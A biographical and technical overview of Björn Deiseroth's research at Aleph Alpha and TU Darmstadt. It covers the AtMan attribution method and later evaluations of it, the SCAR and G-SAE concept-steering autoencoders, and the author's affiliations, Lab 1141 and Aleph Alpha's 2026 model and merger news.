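# Björn Deiseroth: research at TU Darmstadt and Aleph Alpha

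## Career at TU Darmstadt and Aleph Alpha

Björn Deiseroth is a machine-learning researcher who works on large language models. Deiseroth has published research from Aleph Alpha, a company in Heidelberg, Germany, that builds language models for governments and industry, and from the Technical University of Darmstadt (TU Darmstadt), where Kristian Kersting heads a group for artificial intelligence and machine learning.

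Much of Deiseroth's research is on explaining models, by finding which parts of an input led to an output and by finding and steering the concepts that a model represents internally. Deiseroth and various co-authors have also measured how much compression damages a model, and have built models without a conventional tokenizer, the component that splits text into pieces before the model processes it. Nearly all of this research is joint work.

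### How a language model processes text

A language model estimates which piece of text comes next. Given "The capital of France is", a good model puts most of the probability on "Paris". To write a longer answer, the software picks a likely piece, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

These pieces are usually called tokens. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary and replaces each token with its number in that vocabulary. Most tokens are words or parts of words. In models that also accept images, a patch of an image can be a token. Llama 3.1, a widely used family of models from Meta, has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens.

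A token's number only identifies a row in a large table. The model calculates with that row, which is called the token's embedding. In the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 (parameters are the numbers that training adjusts), an embedding is a list of 4,096 numbers. Training shifts the embeddings so that tokens with related uses tend to end up close together. *A Family of LLMs Liberated from Static Vocabularies* (2026), a technical report to which Deiseroth contributed, gives the example of a vocabulary in which "car" is token 7063 and "cars" is token 51808. Before training, their embeddings are unrelated, although the words differ by only one letter. Deiseroth's work on replacing tokenizers starts from this weakness.

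The embeddings then go through a transformer, the neural-network design behind current language models. A transformer is a stack of layers that let each position in the text draw on others. In the sentence "The suitcase would not close because it was too full", for instance, the position of "it" needs information from "suitcase". To arrange this, a layer computes three lists of numbers for every position: a query, a key and a value. The better one position's query matches another position's key, the more of that other position's value flows in. The attention score measures the match. The model multiplies the query and the key entry by entry, adds up the products and divides by the square root of the length of the lists. With the queries, keys and values of a whole text stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, and with $d_h$ for the length of the lists, the calculation is

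$$H = \frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_h}}, \qquad O = \mathrm{softmax}(H)\,V.$$

Here $H$ holds the attention scores. The softmax function turns each row of scores into positive weights that sum to one. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The output $O$ is the weighted average of the values. In models that generate text, a mask prevents each position from using later ones.

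A single attention calculation is easy to inspect, but Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 32 parallel attention calculations in each. One pass through the model therefore produces 1,024 tables of attention scores, with further processing between the layers, and nobody can tell directly from these tables why the model gave a particular answer. AtMan, the explanation method for which Deiseroth is probably best known, works by lowering the attention scores for one part of the input at a time and measuring how the output changes.

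### Why Aleph Alpha wanted explanations

Jonas Andrulis founded Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg in 2019, after several years at Apple. The company promotes "sovereign" AI, a loose term for systems that European customers can inspect and control without depending on a foreign supplier. Many of its target customers work under strict rules.

An official who uses a language model to summarize a benefits file is responsible for the resulting decision. If the summary states that the applicant missed a deadline, the official needs to know which page of the file led to that statement. An explanation that marks the relevant passage lets the official check it. Aleph Alpha's *Pioneering Sovereign, Human-Centric AI*, an overview of the company's research, argues more generally that people find it hard to take responsibility for the output of a black box, and that organizations in regulated fields struggle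 to judge whether an opaque system is suitable and compliant. The company also presents AtMan as a tool developers can use to improve prompts and to spot places where pieces of evidence may contradict each other.

This is a vendor's description of its own products, not evidence that officials used such explanations or made better decisions with them. A marked passage also can't prove that an answer is correct, since a model can rely on the right page and still misread it. But the need for explanations seems real, and it makes hardware cost a constraint on the research that a purely academic group might not feel. Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues (2023) complained in *ATMAN* that the leading explanation methods of the time often forced an operator to leave half of a graphics processor's memory unused during normal service.

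### Affiliations and co-authors

In 2023, the AtMan paper listed Deiseroth's affiliations as Aleph Alpha, TU Darmstadt and the Hessian Center for Artificial Intelligence (hessian.AI). The contact email address was at Aleph Alpha, which is weak evidence that the company was Deiseroth's main workplace. Deiseroth, Mayukh Deb and Samuel Weinbach contributed equally to the paper.

Deiseroth's role at TU Darmstadt is less clear. The affiliation would fit a doctoral candidate, a guest researcher or a part-time employee. A thesis may well exist, but it is unclear from the papers whether Deiseroth has finished one, is still writing one or never started. The start date of any doctorate is unknown, as are the thesis title, examiners and completion date.

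Four co-authors matter most for the research described here:

- Kristian Kersting leads the Darmstadt group. According to ESA's *Prof. Dr. Kristian Kersting*, a profile from the European Space Agency, Kersting is also co-director of hessian.AI and heads a department at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI).
- Patrick Schramowski signed the AtMan paper from TU Darmstadt, hessian.AI, DFKI and LAION, a non-profit organization that publishes open datasets for machine learning.
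- Manuel Brack signed it from TU Darmstadt and DFKI.
- Samuel Weinbach signed it from Aleph Alpha alone.

The table below shows which works each of the four co-wrote with Deiseroth. The author lists for 2024 and for GermanWeb come from his author page in the ACL Anthology, the main public archive of research on language processing.

| Year | Work | Subject | Deiseroth's place among the authors | Shared with |
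|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | AtMan | Explaining outputs | First of six, equal with two others | Kersting, Schramowski, Brack, Weinbach |
| 2024 | Divergent Token Metrics | Damage from compression | First of seven | Kersting, Schramowski |
| 2024 | T-FREE | Embeddings without a tokenizer | First of five | Kersting, Schramowski, Brack, Weinbach |
| 2025 | HAT | Models that read and write bytes | Second of four | None of the four |
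| 2026 | GermanWeb | German training data | Last of eight | None of the four |

The Darmstadt names drop out of the table's last two rows, which is weak evidence of a move away from the university and toward the company's own model-building. The table covers only a handful of papers and leaves out SCAR and G-SAE, two methods for steering concepts inside a language model. The change in author position may also suggest a supervisory role, since the last place in machine learning often goes to the person who supervised the work, and the GermanWeb list is not alphabetical. That convention is loose, however, and author position does not establish a job title.

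Three projects fall outside this main line of research, and it is unclear how much Deiseroth contributed to each. LogicRank reranks the candidate images from a text-to-image system to put those that fit the prompt first. MultiFusion joins existing pre-trained models to generate images from prompts that mix several languages and combine text with pictures in any order. A study by Katharina Hämmerl and colleagues examined whether the moral biases of language models differ from one language to another.

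### Lab 1141

On August 21, 2024, Aleph Alpha announced Lab 1141, a partnership that formalized the cooperation between TU Darmstadt and the company's research arm, Aleph Alpha Research (Aleph Alpha, 2024). The lab's stated purpose is to make generative AI more explainable, safe and transparent, and to narrow the gap between academic research and industrial development. The announcement also lists improving Aleph Alpha's products as an aim.

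Aleph Alpha Research funds new doctoral positions at TU Darmstadt through fellowships, and the team also includes industrial PhD roles. The partners also planned joint symposia and internships for doctoral students at Aleph Alpha. The announcement did not include a budget or the number of posts. Hütig (2024) explains in *Lab 1141 for safe and transparent GenAI* that the digits in Lab 1141's name are the alphabet positions of the letters in AA, for Aleph Alpha, and DA, for Darmstadt.

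Kersting welcomed the lab on the university's behalf, and Yasser Jadidi, then joint head of research at Aleph Alpha Research, spoke for the company. Neither the company's nor the university's announcement mentions Deiseroth, and nothing else links Deiseroth to a post at the lab. Deiseroth was already affiliated with both the university and the company before the lab existed.

An arrangement like this appeals to both sides because the company has computing power and data that a university group would struggle to afford, and the university has doctoral students. It also means that a company pays for some of the research into whether models like its own are transparent. Such funding is common in machine learning and doesn't justify dismissing the results, but it makes tests by outsiders more valuable.

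### Present role, Kolibri and the Cohere merger

The most precise record of Deiseroth's work at the company is the contributor list in *A Family of LLMs Liberated from Static Vocabularies*, a March 2026 report on language models with up to 70 billion parameters, all built on HAT. He is listed under the affiliation Aleph Alpha Research as one of eight core contributors to pre-training data, the large body of text from which a model first learns. The report defines core contributors as people who spent more than half of the project time on that line of work.

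Those same eight people wrote the GermanWeb paper, so the work it describes was very likely at least part of their data work on these models. Surprisingly, the report does not list Deiseroth under architecture, although it lists all three of Deiseroth's co-authors on the 2025 paper that introduced HAT there. By the time of these models, Deiseroth's documented contribution had moved from designing the network to preparing the text that goes into it. Weinbach also appears in the report, as one of the project's two coordinators, alongside Jadidi.

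Aleph Alpha released the language model Kolibri on October 3, 2026. *Aleph Alpha Kolibri* (Kumar, 2026) describes a German and English model with 78 billion parameters, of which it uses only about 3.5 billion for each token. It is a mixture of experts, which means that part of the network is divided into many sub-networks and only a few run at a time, saving computation. Aleph Alpha trained Kolibri from scratch on infrastructure in Germany and Finland and published the weights under the Apache 2.0 license, so anyone can download and run the model. It is intended for public administration and industry, according to Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *Aleph Alpha* (2026).

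*I play of the cello* (2026), a study of multilingual language models, lists Deiseroth in its references as a co-author of the Kolibri technical report. The entry credits Aleph Alpha and 66 people but prints only 18 names, in alphabetical order, so the position of Deiseroth's name doesn't indicate the size or kind of contribution. The credit shows that Deiseroth took part in Aleph Alpha's main model project of 2026. Deiseroth's current job title is unknown, as is whether the affiliation with TU Darmstadt continues.

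On September 16, 2026, Aleph Alpha and the Canadian AI company Cohere agreed to merge into a transatlantic company for sovereign AI, in a deal reportedly worth $20 billion (Deutscher, 2026, *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal*). In early October, when Kolibri came out, Pforzheimer-Zeitung still described the merger as agreed, not completed. It is unclear whether the deal has closed since then, or how it affects the research group in Heidelberg and the partnership with Darmstadt.

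## AtMan: finding which inputs a model relied on

AtMan, short for attention manipulation, estimates how much each part of an input contributed to a model's output. Deiseroth and five co-authors presented it in 2023 at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. AtMan gives every input token a relevance score, which software can display as highlighting over a text or an image.

### Gradient-based and perturbation methods

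A gradient-based method runs the model normally, then works backwards through its layers to compute how strongly a small change in each input would affect the output. Training uses the same backward calculation, called backpropagation. Backpropagation needs the intermediate results of every layer, so the software has to keep them in memory. According to Deiseroth and colleagues, this takes almost twice the memory of a normal run.

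A perturbation method changes part of the input, runs the model again and measures how the output changes. This takes little extra memory but many runs. LIME and SHAP, two popular perturbation methods, test many combinations of missing inputs, which takes several hundred thousand runs for a large language model. Deleting words also creates odd text, and the model may be reacting to that instead of to the missing information.

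AtMan is a perturbation method that needs only about one run per token. It leaves the tokens in place and weakens the model's attention to them.

### The algorithm

The user first chooses a target, which is the piece of output to explain. AtMan then works as follows:

1. Run the model on the full input and record the cross-entropy of the target. This is the negative logarithm of the target's probability, so a high value means that the model did not expect the target. If the target has several tokens, take the average.
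2. Choose one input token and multiply all the attention scores that other positions give it by $1-f$. Do this in every layer and in every head, as the parallel attention calculations within a layer are called.
3. Run the model again and record the new cross-entropy.
4. Subtract the original cross-entropy from the new one. The difference is the token's relevance.
5. Restore the scores and repeat for the next token.

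In symbols, with $H_{*,i}$ for the column of attention scores that belongs to token $i$, and $L$ for the cross-entropy of the target,

$$\widetilde{H}_{*,i} = (1-f)\,H_{*,i}, \qquad R_i = L_{\text{token } i \text{ suppressed}} - L_{\text{original}}.$$

Deiseroth and colleagues set $f$ to 0.9, which leaves a tenth of each score. A negative $f$ makes the scores larger, and they used this to push a model's continuation towards one word of the prompt.

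The paper's worked example is the prompt "Ben likes to eat burgers and" with the target "fries". The original cross-entropy is 1.72, a probability of about 18%. Suppressing "burgers" has the largest effect, with a score of 14.2. It is unclear from the paper whether 14.2 is the new cross-entropy or the rise above 1.72. Either way, the probability of "fries" falls below one in a million, so the prediction clearly depended on "burgers".

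### Suppressing similar image patches together

Removing one token at a time works badly when the input contains the same information twice. If a text mentions burgers in two places, the model can still predict "fries" after either mention is removed, so both appear irrelevant. Images have this problem almost everywhere because an object, such as a panda, usually covers many patches, and removing one leaves the rest of the object in the input.

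AtMan therefore suppresses similar tokens together. It compares the embeddings of all input tokens by cosine similarity, a measure that runs from −1 to 1 and equals 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. When AtMan suppresses token $i$, it also suppresses every token $k$ whose similarity $s_{i,k}$ to it is at least 0.7. The paper's formula simplifies to multiplying the scores of token $k$ by

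$$1 - f\,s_{i,k}.$$

With $f = 0.9$, the chosen token's scores fall to 10% of their original values, and those of a token with a similarity of 0.8 fall to 28%. Scores for tokens below the similarity threshold don't change. In the paper's tests on images, this method worked better than suppressing single tokens or masking a token completely.

### Results on text and images

The main experiment on text used GPT-J, an open language model with 6 billion parameters, and SQuAD, a collection of paragraphs with questions whose answers appear word for word in the paragraph. The researchers used each method to explain the model's answer and checked whether the relevance fell on the passage that human annotators had marked. The marked answers averaged only 3.4 tokens, in paragraphs that averaged 153.

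The image tests used MAGMA-6B, a model that takes both images and text, and 27,871 images from the OpenImages dataset. The prompt was "This is a picture of", and the human labels outlined the object.

Precision here is the share of all relevance that falls on the labeled tokens. Recall is the average score of the labeled tokens after every score is divided by the highest one. If three tokens score 8, 1 and 1 and only the first is labeled, precision is 80% and recall is 100%. Giving every token the same score would also give 100% recall, so recall means little without precision.

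| Method | Mean average precision, SQuAD | Mean average precision, OpenImages |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | not tested | 55.2 |
| Input × Gradient | 51.7 | 59.1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 49.5 | 60.5 |
| Chefer et al. | 72.7 | 58.3 |
| AtMan | 73.7 | 65.5 |

The strongest competing method on text, by Hila Chefer, Shir Gur and Lior Wolf, combines gradients with attention. AtMan scored only one point higher on SQuAD, but the gap widens to 4.3 points (81.8 against 77.5) when the average leaves out the best and worst quarters of the examples. Chefer's method had slightly higher overall recall than AtMan, which reached 93.4.

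The image results are harder to interpret than they look, because the labeled object covered 56% of the image on average. A method that gave every patch the same score would therefore have a precision of about 56. Grad-CAM did no better than that, and AtMan did about ten points better. The equivalent baseline on SQuAD is around 2, so the scores there are much more impressive. AtMan also had the best recall on OpenImages, at 15.7 in the main results and 13.7 in the appendix, against 11.7 for Chefer's method.

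AtMan had some advantages in the image test. The authors chose both $f$ and the similarity threshold by testing values on a random subset of OpenImages, and did no comparable tuning for the gradient-based methods. MAGMA also contains adapters, small extra layers that connect image input to an existing language model, and the authors suspect that these hurt Chefer's method. AtMan still led on BLIP, a model without adapters, by 64.6 to 59.7. The gap was smaller than on MAGMA, but it suggests that the adapters don't explain the whole difference.

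### Memory and computing time

On a single processor with 80 GB of memory, AtMan needed about as much memory as a plain run of the model, and only slightly more for longer inputs. Chefer's method needed more than twice as much and ran out of memory on the larger models and longer inputs. Even after the authors reduced its memory use, it could not explain a 34-billion-parameter model within 80 GB.

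However, AtMan is slower than Chefer's method. It took between one and three seconds to explain a whole image of 144 tokens, roughly ten times as long. A text of 1,024 tokens needs 1,024 extra runs if AtMan scores each token separately. The runs are independent, so a company with idle processors can do them at the same time, but the total computation stays the same.

Users can also reduce the number of runs by suppressing whole phrases. The AtMan paper split an employment contract of about 500 tokens into some 50 chunks, which took 50 runs. When the model was asked for the contract's date in the format dd-mm-yy, AtMan highlighted the chunk with "2nd day of November in the year 1943". When the model was asked which country the contract was based on, AtMan highlighted the reference to Michigan. For a document like this, a highlighted phrase is probably also more useful than scattered word fragments.

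The memory advantage has since become smaller. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) introduced a rival method that works backwards through the model but can use checkpointing, which means storing only some intermediate results and recomputing the others. It needs the equivalent of a few runs, regardless of input length. But perturbation still had the advantage for the largest models in the paper's own measurements. On a machine with four 40 GB processors, perturbation could handle a 70-billion-parameter model with an input of 4,096 tokens, whereas AttnLRP ran out of memory even with checkpointing.

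### A problem with multiplying attention scores

AtMan's equation has a weakness that simple arithmetic brings out. Attention scores can be negative, and multiplying a negative number by 0.1 makes it larger. Consider a position that draws on just two tokens, where the second token has a score of 0. AtMan multiplies the first token's score by 0.1, and softmax gives these weights before and after:

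| First token's score | Its weight | Score after multiplying by 0.1 | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| −2 | 0.12 | −0.2 | 0.45 |

In the first row, AtMan suppresses the token as intended. In the second row, the token's weight almost quadruples, so the token gains influence at this position.

Even when no weight changes in the wrong direction, AtMan could give different explanations for two models that behave identically. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so the pairs (2, 0) and (0, −2) give the same weights. Multiplying the first score by 0.1 lowers the first token's weight to 0.55 for the first pair but leaves it unchanged for the second, where that score is 0.

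Deiseroth and colleagues came close to this point in their appendix, where they noted that a score of 0 doesn't remove a token, since softmax still gives it a positive weight. They tried adding the logarithm of a factor to the score instead of multiplying the score by the factor. Adding the logarithm of 0.1 lowers the weight whether the score is positive or negative. The weight falls from 0.88 to 0.42 in the first row of the table and from 0.12 to 0.01 in the second. In their image tests, this variant did slightly better for single tokens but slightly worse when combined with correlated suppression, so they kept the multiplication.

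It is unclear how often the sign problem matters in a real model. AtMan changes thousands of scores at once, and the good SQuAD results suggest that the intended effect often dominates. But a user can't tell from the highlighting whether it did in a particular case.

### Do human labels show that an explanation is faithful?

An explanation is faithful if it identifies the inputs that the model used. Both of the original experiments instead measured whether the explanation agreed with a human's idea of the relevant evidence, which the model may not have used. For example, a model that knows from training that Paris is the capital of France can answer a question about it without using the paragraph provided. A faithful method should then give the paragraph little relevance, but this would lower the method's score on SQuAD.

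The same can happen with images. Scientific American's 2023 article *New Tool Reveals How AI Makes Decisions* describes how AtMan traced a model's answer "panda" mainly to the animal's face. If the model did rely on the face, this is a good explanation, but its recall against an outline of the whole panda would be poor.

Deiseroth and colleagues knew about this problem, so they chose tasks with obvious answers, where a competent model has little reason to use anything but the labeled evidence. Agreement with the labels is therefore a reasonable sign of faithfulness on these tasks, but not on tasks where the evidence is spread out, such as judging the tone of a review.

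Grammar provides more reliable labels. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) did not include AtMan, but it tested other methods' explanations of why a model chose a singular or plural verb, a choice that should depend on the verb's subject.

A more direct test is to remove the supposedly important tokens and check whether the model's prediction gets worse. Achtibat and colleagues removed tokens in two orders, most relevant first and least relevant first, and plotted the model's output for the target each time. The faithfulness score is the area between the two curves. A random ranking scores about zero, and higher is better.

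### Later comparisons

Achtibat and colleagues ran both kinds of test on AtMan and on their own method, AttnLRP. AttnLRP divides the output score among the inputs of each operation, layer by layer, back to the tokens.

| Test | Model | Random | AtMan | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, ImageNet photos | ViT-B-16 | 0.01 | 0.70 | 6.19 |
| Faithfulness, IMDB film reviews | LLaMA 2 7B | −0.01 | −0.20 | 2.50 |
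| Faithfulness, Wikipedia text | LLaMA 2 7B | −0.07 | 3.31 | 10.93 |
| Top token lies in the answer, SQuAD v2 | Mixtral 8x7B | 0.03 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| Overlap with the labeled answer, SQuAD v2 | Mixtral 8x7B | 0.09 | 0.83 | 0.72 |

AtMan overlapped with the human labels more than any other method tested on Mixtral, but on film reviews it was no more faithful than a random ranking. This is strong evidence that good agreement with labels on question answering doesn't establish faithfulness in general. The film review result is surprising because AtMan is itself a perturbation method, so a test based on removing tokens should suit it. This may be because AtMan suppresses one token, or one group of similar tokens, at a time, whereas the test removes more and more of the input.

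Achtibat and colleagues were promoting a competing method, but they seem to have treated AtMan fairly. They searched for good suppression factors and settled on 0.7 for Mixtral and 0.9 for Flan-T5-XL. Their examples show that AtMan can be uneven. With Flan-T5-XL, it correctly gave high relevance to the answer "18", but it gave about as much to the word "much" in the question. With Mixtral, it failed to highlight "France" in a passage that answered the question of where Normandy is.

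A second group, Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025), found AtMan even weaker in *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*. They adapted its public code to Llama 3.1 8B and tested it on 350 SQuAD 2.0 examples, measuring how well each method ranked the answer's tokens above the rest of the paragraph. A perfect score was 1. AtMan scored 0.315, AttnLRP 0.565, and their own method, MACS, 0.601. Ranking tokens at random scored 0.113.

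Lan and colleagues also compared AtMan with attention rollout, an older method that multiplies the attention weights of successive layers. AtMan located answers better than rollout, which scored 0.147, but scored slightly lower on both of the study's faithfulness measures. The margins of error overlap, so it is safer to conclude that AtMan was no better than rollout on those measures. Achtibat and colleagues had found that AtMan performed much better than rollout on Wikipedia text, so which method does better seems to depend on the model and the test.

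It is also unclear why AtMan did so much worse at finding answers on Llama than on Mixtral. The two groups used different models, measures and code, and any of these could be the cause. Deiseroth and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply to either evaluation.

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) showed that the relevance scores from AttnLRP's rule for multiplication depend on the order of the calculation. Take $2 \times 3 \times 4 = 24$. Multiplying 2 by 3 first gives the three numbers relevance scores of 6, 6 and 12, while multiplying 3 by 4 first gives them 12, 6 and 6. AtMan has a similar flaw, as the pairs of attention scores above show. The 2025 paper also found that an older relative of AttnLRP agreed better with the effect of leaving a token out, so which method does best depends partly on the test.

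By 2026, some published comparisons no longer included AtMan. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) used AttnLRP to diagnose model failures and compared it with a closely related method and a plain gradient method. One comparison of eight methods in *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) included AttnLRP but not AtMan. The newer VTRACE outperformed AttnLRP on the image benchmark MMStar, scoring 0.726 to AttnLRP's 0.646 in a test that restores the most relevant inputs first.

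However, researchers still use the method of leaving out one piece at a time. In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) applied it to the reasoning that models now write before answering. They delete one step at a time and measure how much less probable each later step becomes. As with AtMan's chunks, the number of runs grows only in proportion to the number of pieces, which makes long texts manageable.

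### Use in Aleph Alpha's products

According to Scientific American, Aleph Alpha built AtMan into Luminous, its language model at the time, in mid-April 2023. Users could try it for free in the company's online playground. Deiseroth suggested in the article that a bank could use such explanations to check whether an algorithm had relied on skin color or gender when judging someone's creditworthiness. This would catch direct use of those details but could easily miss indirect discrimination, because a model can infer much of the same information from a name or an address.

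Aleph Alpha later carried the method over to its Pharia products. Its documentation page *Explainability* describes a feature that uses AtMan to suppress parts of a prompt and report how the probability of the completion changes. In one example, the word "French" makes the completion "pizza" less likely and so receives a negative score. Developers can request these scores from their own software through an interface described in the company's *Explanation*.

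The documentation also recommends the feature for detecting hallucinations, which are plausible but false or invented statements. The company treats an answer as a hallucination if the supplied text contributed nothing to it. If the text contributed a lot, the company assumes the answer came from the text and is not a hallucination.

An answer can be true even if the model drew on general knowledge instead of the input, and it can be false if the model misread the passage it used. If a text states the same fact twice and AtMan suppresses only one of the statements, the text may also appear irrelevant. Schramowski gave more modest advice in Scientific American, which was that users should check an answer thoroughly when the input had little influence on it.

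## Finding and steering concepts inside a language model

AtMan estimates which parts of an input affected the output. SCAR and G-SAE, two later methods that Deiseroth helped develop, work on the model's internal representations instead. They tie a concept, such as toxic language, to a known place in those representations and let a user strengthen or weaken that concept as the model generates text.

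Ruben Härle of TU Darmstadt is the first author of both papers. Deiseroth is fourth of six authors on *SCAR* (Härle, Friedrich and colleagues, 2024), a workshop paper whose title stands for Sparse Conditioned Autoencoders. *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity* (Härle, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) introduces Guided Sparse Autoencoders (G-SAE). Deiseroth is fourth of seven authors in its NeurIPS record and fifth in the preprint. Both papers list Lab 1141 among Deiseroth's affiliations, so Deiseroth had a formal connection to the lab, but they don't give job titles.

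### How a sparse autoencoder works

As a language model processes a text, each layer passes on a list of numbers, called the activation, for every position in the text. In Llama 3 8B, this list has 4,096 entries. A person usually can't tell from the entries which concepts the model is representing.

A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activation in a form that may be easier to read. Its encoder turns the 4,096 numbers into a longer list of features, 24,576 in the G-SAE experiments, and keeps only the 2,048 highest. Its decoder then tries to rebuild the original activation from the features that remain. With $x$ for the activation, $f$ for the features and $\hat{x}$ for the reconstruction,

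$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the step that selects and rescales the highest values. Training adjusts the weights $W$ and offsets $b$ to make the reconstruction accurate. Each feature has its own column in $W_{\text{dec}}$, which the decoder scales by how active the feature is and adds to the reconstruction.

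Researchers hope that each feature will stand for a single concept, a property known as monosemanticity. But ordinary training only rewards accurate reconstruction from a few features. An autoencoder could achieve this with separate features for swear words, threats and insults, and none for toxicity as a whole. Switching off the swearing feature would then leave the threats in place. As Härle and colleagues point out, even two autoencoders trained on the same data can learn different features, so a particular concept is not guaranteed to have its own feature.

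### SCAR: tying one feature to a label

SCAR reserves one feature for a chosen concept and trains it with labeled examples:

1. Collect texts with a label $y$, which is 1 for toxic texts and 0 for the others.
2. Run the texts through the language model and record the activations at one layer. The model's own weights stay fixed.
3. Train the autoencoder to reconstruct these activations and, at the same time, to make the reserved feature match the label.

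Training minimizes the sum of two losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\lVert \hat{x} - x \rVert^2}{\lVert x \rVert^2} \;-\; \big[\,y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,\big].$$

The fraction is the reconstruction error. The rest is the cross-entropy between the label and $p$, the reserved feature's value on a scale from 0 to 1. For a toxic text, this part of the loss is about 0.11 when $p$ is 0.9 and 2.30 when $p$ is 0.1, so training pushes the feature up. The other features have no labels and can represent whatever helps the reconstruction.

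Some datasets label only whole texts. Every token then gets the label of its text, so even "the" counts as toxic in a toxic text. In the 2025 paper, Härle and colleagues expect such errors to average out over many texts.

The software reads the reserved feature to detect toxicity, and raises or lowers it to steer the model. The decoder then turns the altered features into a new activation for the remaining layers. The project page for *SCAR* gives an example with the prompt "The woman on the side of the street". Without steering, Llama 3 8B continued with a woman whose sign said she was hungry. With the toxicity feature turned up, the sign said she was a sex slave and needed help. The second continuation is more disturbing but doesn't insult anyone, so the feature may cover grim subjects as well as toxic language.

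SCAR reduced toxicity by about 15% on average and up to 30%, with little effect on standard tests of text quality. An autoencoder trained without the label loss could not control toxicity in this way. A later workshop paper, *Resilient Multi-Concept Steering in LLMs via Enhanced Sparse "Conditioned" Autoencoders*, extended SCAR to several concepts and reduced toxicity while making the text more Shakespearean.

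### The monosemanticity score

The 2025 paper's feature monosemanticity score (FMS) measures how far a single feature captures a concept. It uses a decision tree, a simple classifier that sorts texts by asking whether particular features are above or below a threshold. The calculation combines three quantities:

- Capacity, $a_0$, is the accuracy of the best single feature at predicting the label.
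- Local disentanglement is $2(a_0 - a_1)$, where $a_1$ is the accuracy of the best remaining feature after removing the first. It is high if no other feature can replace the first.
- Global disentanglement is 1 minus the average gain in accuracy over $a_0$ as the tree grows and uses more features. It is high if the extra features add little.

The score is then

$$\text{FMS@1} = a_0 \times \frac{\text{local} + \text{global}}{2}.$$

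Suppose half the texts are toxic and the best feature classifies 90% of all the texts correctly. Without it, the next best reaches 60%, so local disentanglement is 2 × (0.90 − 0.60) = 0.60. Trees of increasing depth reach 90%, 95% and 100%. Their gains over the single feature are 0, 0.05 and 0.10, which average 0.05, so global disentanglement is 1 − 0.05 = 0.95. The score is 0.90 × (0.60 + 0.95) / 2, or about 0.70.

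Härle and colleagues tested three kinds of concept on Llama 3 8B. The toxicity data came from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of toxic and harmless texts. The style data paired Shakespeare's lines with modern versions, and the privacy data had labels for 24 kinds of personal information, such as names and phone numbers.

| Concept | Best feature's accuracy, ordinary autoencoder | Best feature's accuracy, G-SAE | FMS@1, ordinary autoencoder | FMS@1, G-SAE |
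|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Shakespearean style | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.28 | 0.57 |
| Privacy, average | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.28 | 0.62 |

For every concept, G-SAE's best feature was the one that training had reserved for that concept. The ordinary autoencoder needed 41 features on average to match that feature's accuracy, and more than 750 for some concepts, such as user names. G-SAE's better result is unsurprising because it trains on the same kind of labels that the score uses, but the size of the difference is still informative.

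The paper describes G-SAE as roughly twice as monosemantic as the ordinary autoencoder, but the scores don't support that ratio, because features with no information about the label would still score 0.25, almost as much as the ordinary autoencoder. Capacity would be 0.5, local disentanglement 0 and global disentanglement 1, since adding more features would not help either. The appendix also reports scores using the harmonic mean, which is zero if either kind of disentanglement is zero. These average 0.03 for the ordinary autoencoder and 0.38 for G-SAE. The researchers preferred the ordinary mean because the harmonic mean reacts too strongly to small fluctuations near zero.

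The score also depends on the concept. G-SAE's second-best toxicity feature responded mainly to swear words, which predict toxicity well. Such a feature lowers local disentanglement even if the reserved feature captures toxicity perfectly. The authors suggest splitting toxicity into narrower concepts, such as profanity and hate speech.

### Steering with G-SAE

G-SAE can reserve a feature for each of several concepts. For steering, it adds the concept's decoder column, $D$, directly to the activation:

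$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \alpha\,\lVert x \rVert\,\frac{D}{\lVert D \rVert}.$$

The user sets $\alpha$, which was −0.4 in the toxicity experiments. This value adds a vector that points away from toxicity and is 40% as long as the activation. When steering several concepts at once, G-SAE also scales each vector by how strongly its concept is present, so the vector for phone numbers has little effect on a text without them.

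Härle and colleagues compared G-SAE with an ordinary autoencoder and four other steering methods. PreADD and Model Arithmetic combine the model's predictions under different prompts, while ICV and DiffVec add a vector computed from example texts. The success rate below averages two scores, one for the desired change and one for text quality as rated by another language model.

| Method | Less toxicity | More Shakespearean | Both at once | Fewer privacy violations |
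|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-SAE | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| Ordinary autoencoder | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| DiffVec | 0.97 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.42 |
| ICV | 0.97 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.42 |
| PreADD | 0.92 | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.40 |
| Model Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| No steering | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.41 |

G-SAE barely beat DiffVec on toxicity and tied with it on the combined task, so the extra work of training an autoencoder gained little there. Its gains on style and privacy were larger. But the privacy score averages the reduction in violations with a quality score. The unsteered model reduces violations by 0% by definition, so its 0.41 implies a quality score of 0.82. If G-SAE kept the same quality, its 0.53 would mean it removed only about 24% of the violations.

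According to the project page for *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity*, the judge models' scores showed no notable loss of grammar or coherence, but this holds only for the smaller models. Steering cut toxicity by 91% on Llama 3 8B and lowered the grammar and spelling score by 1.1%. On Llama 3 70B, it cut toxicity by 86% and lowered the grammar and spelling score by 12%. Both tests used the same $\alpha$, so a weaker setting might have done less damage to the larger model's text.

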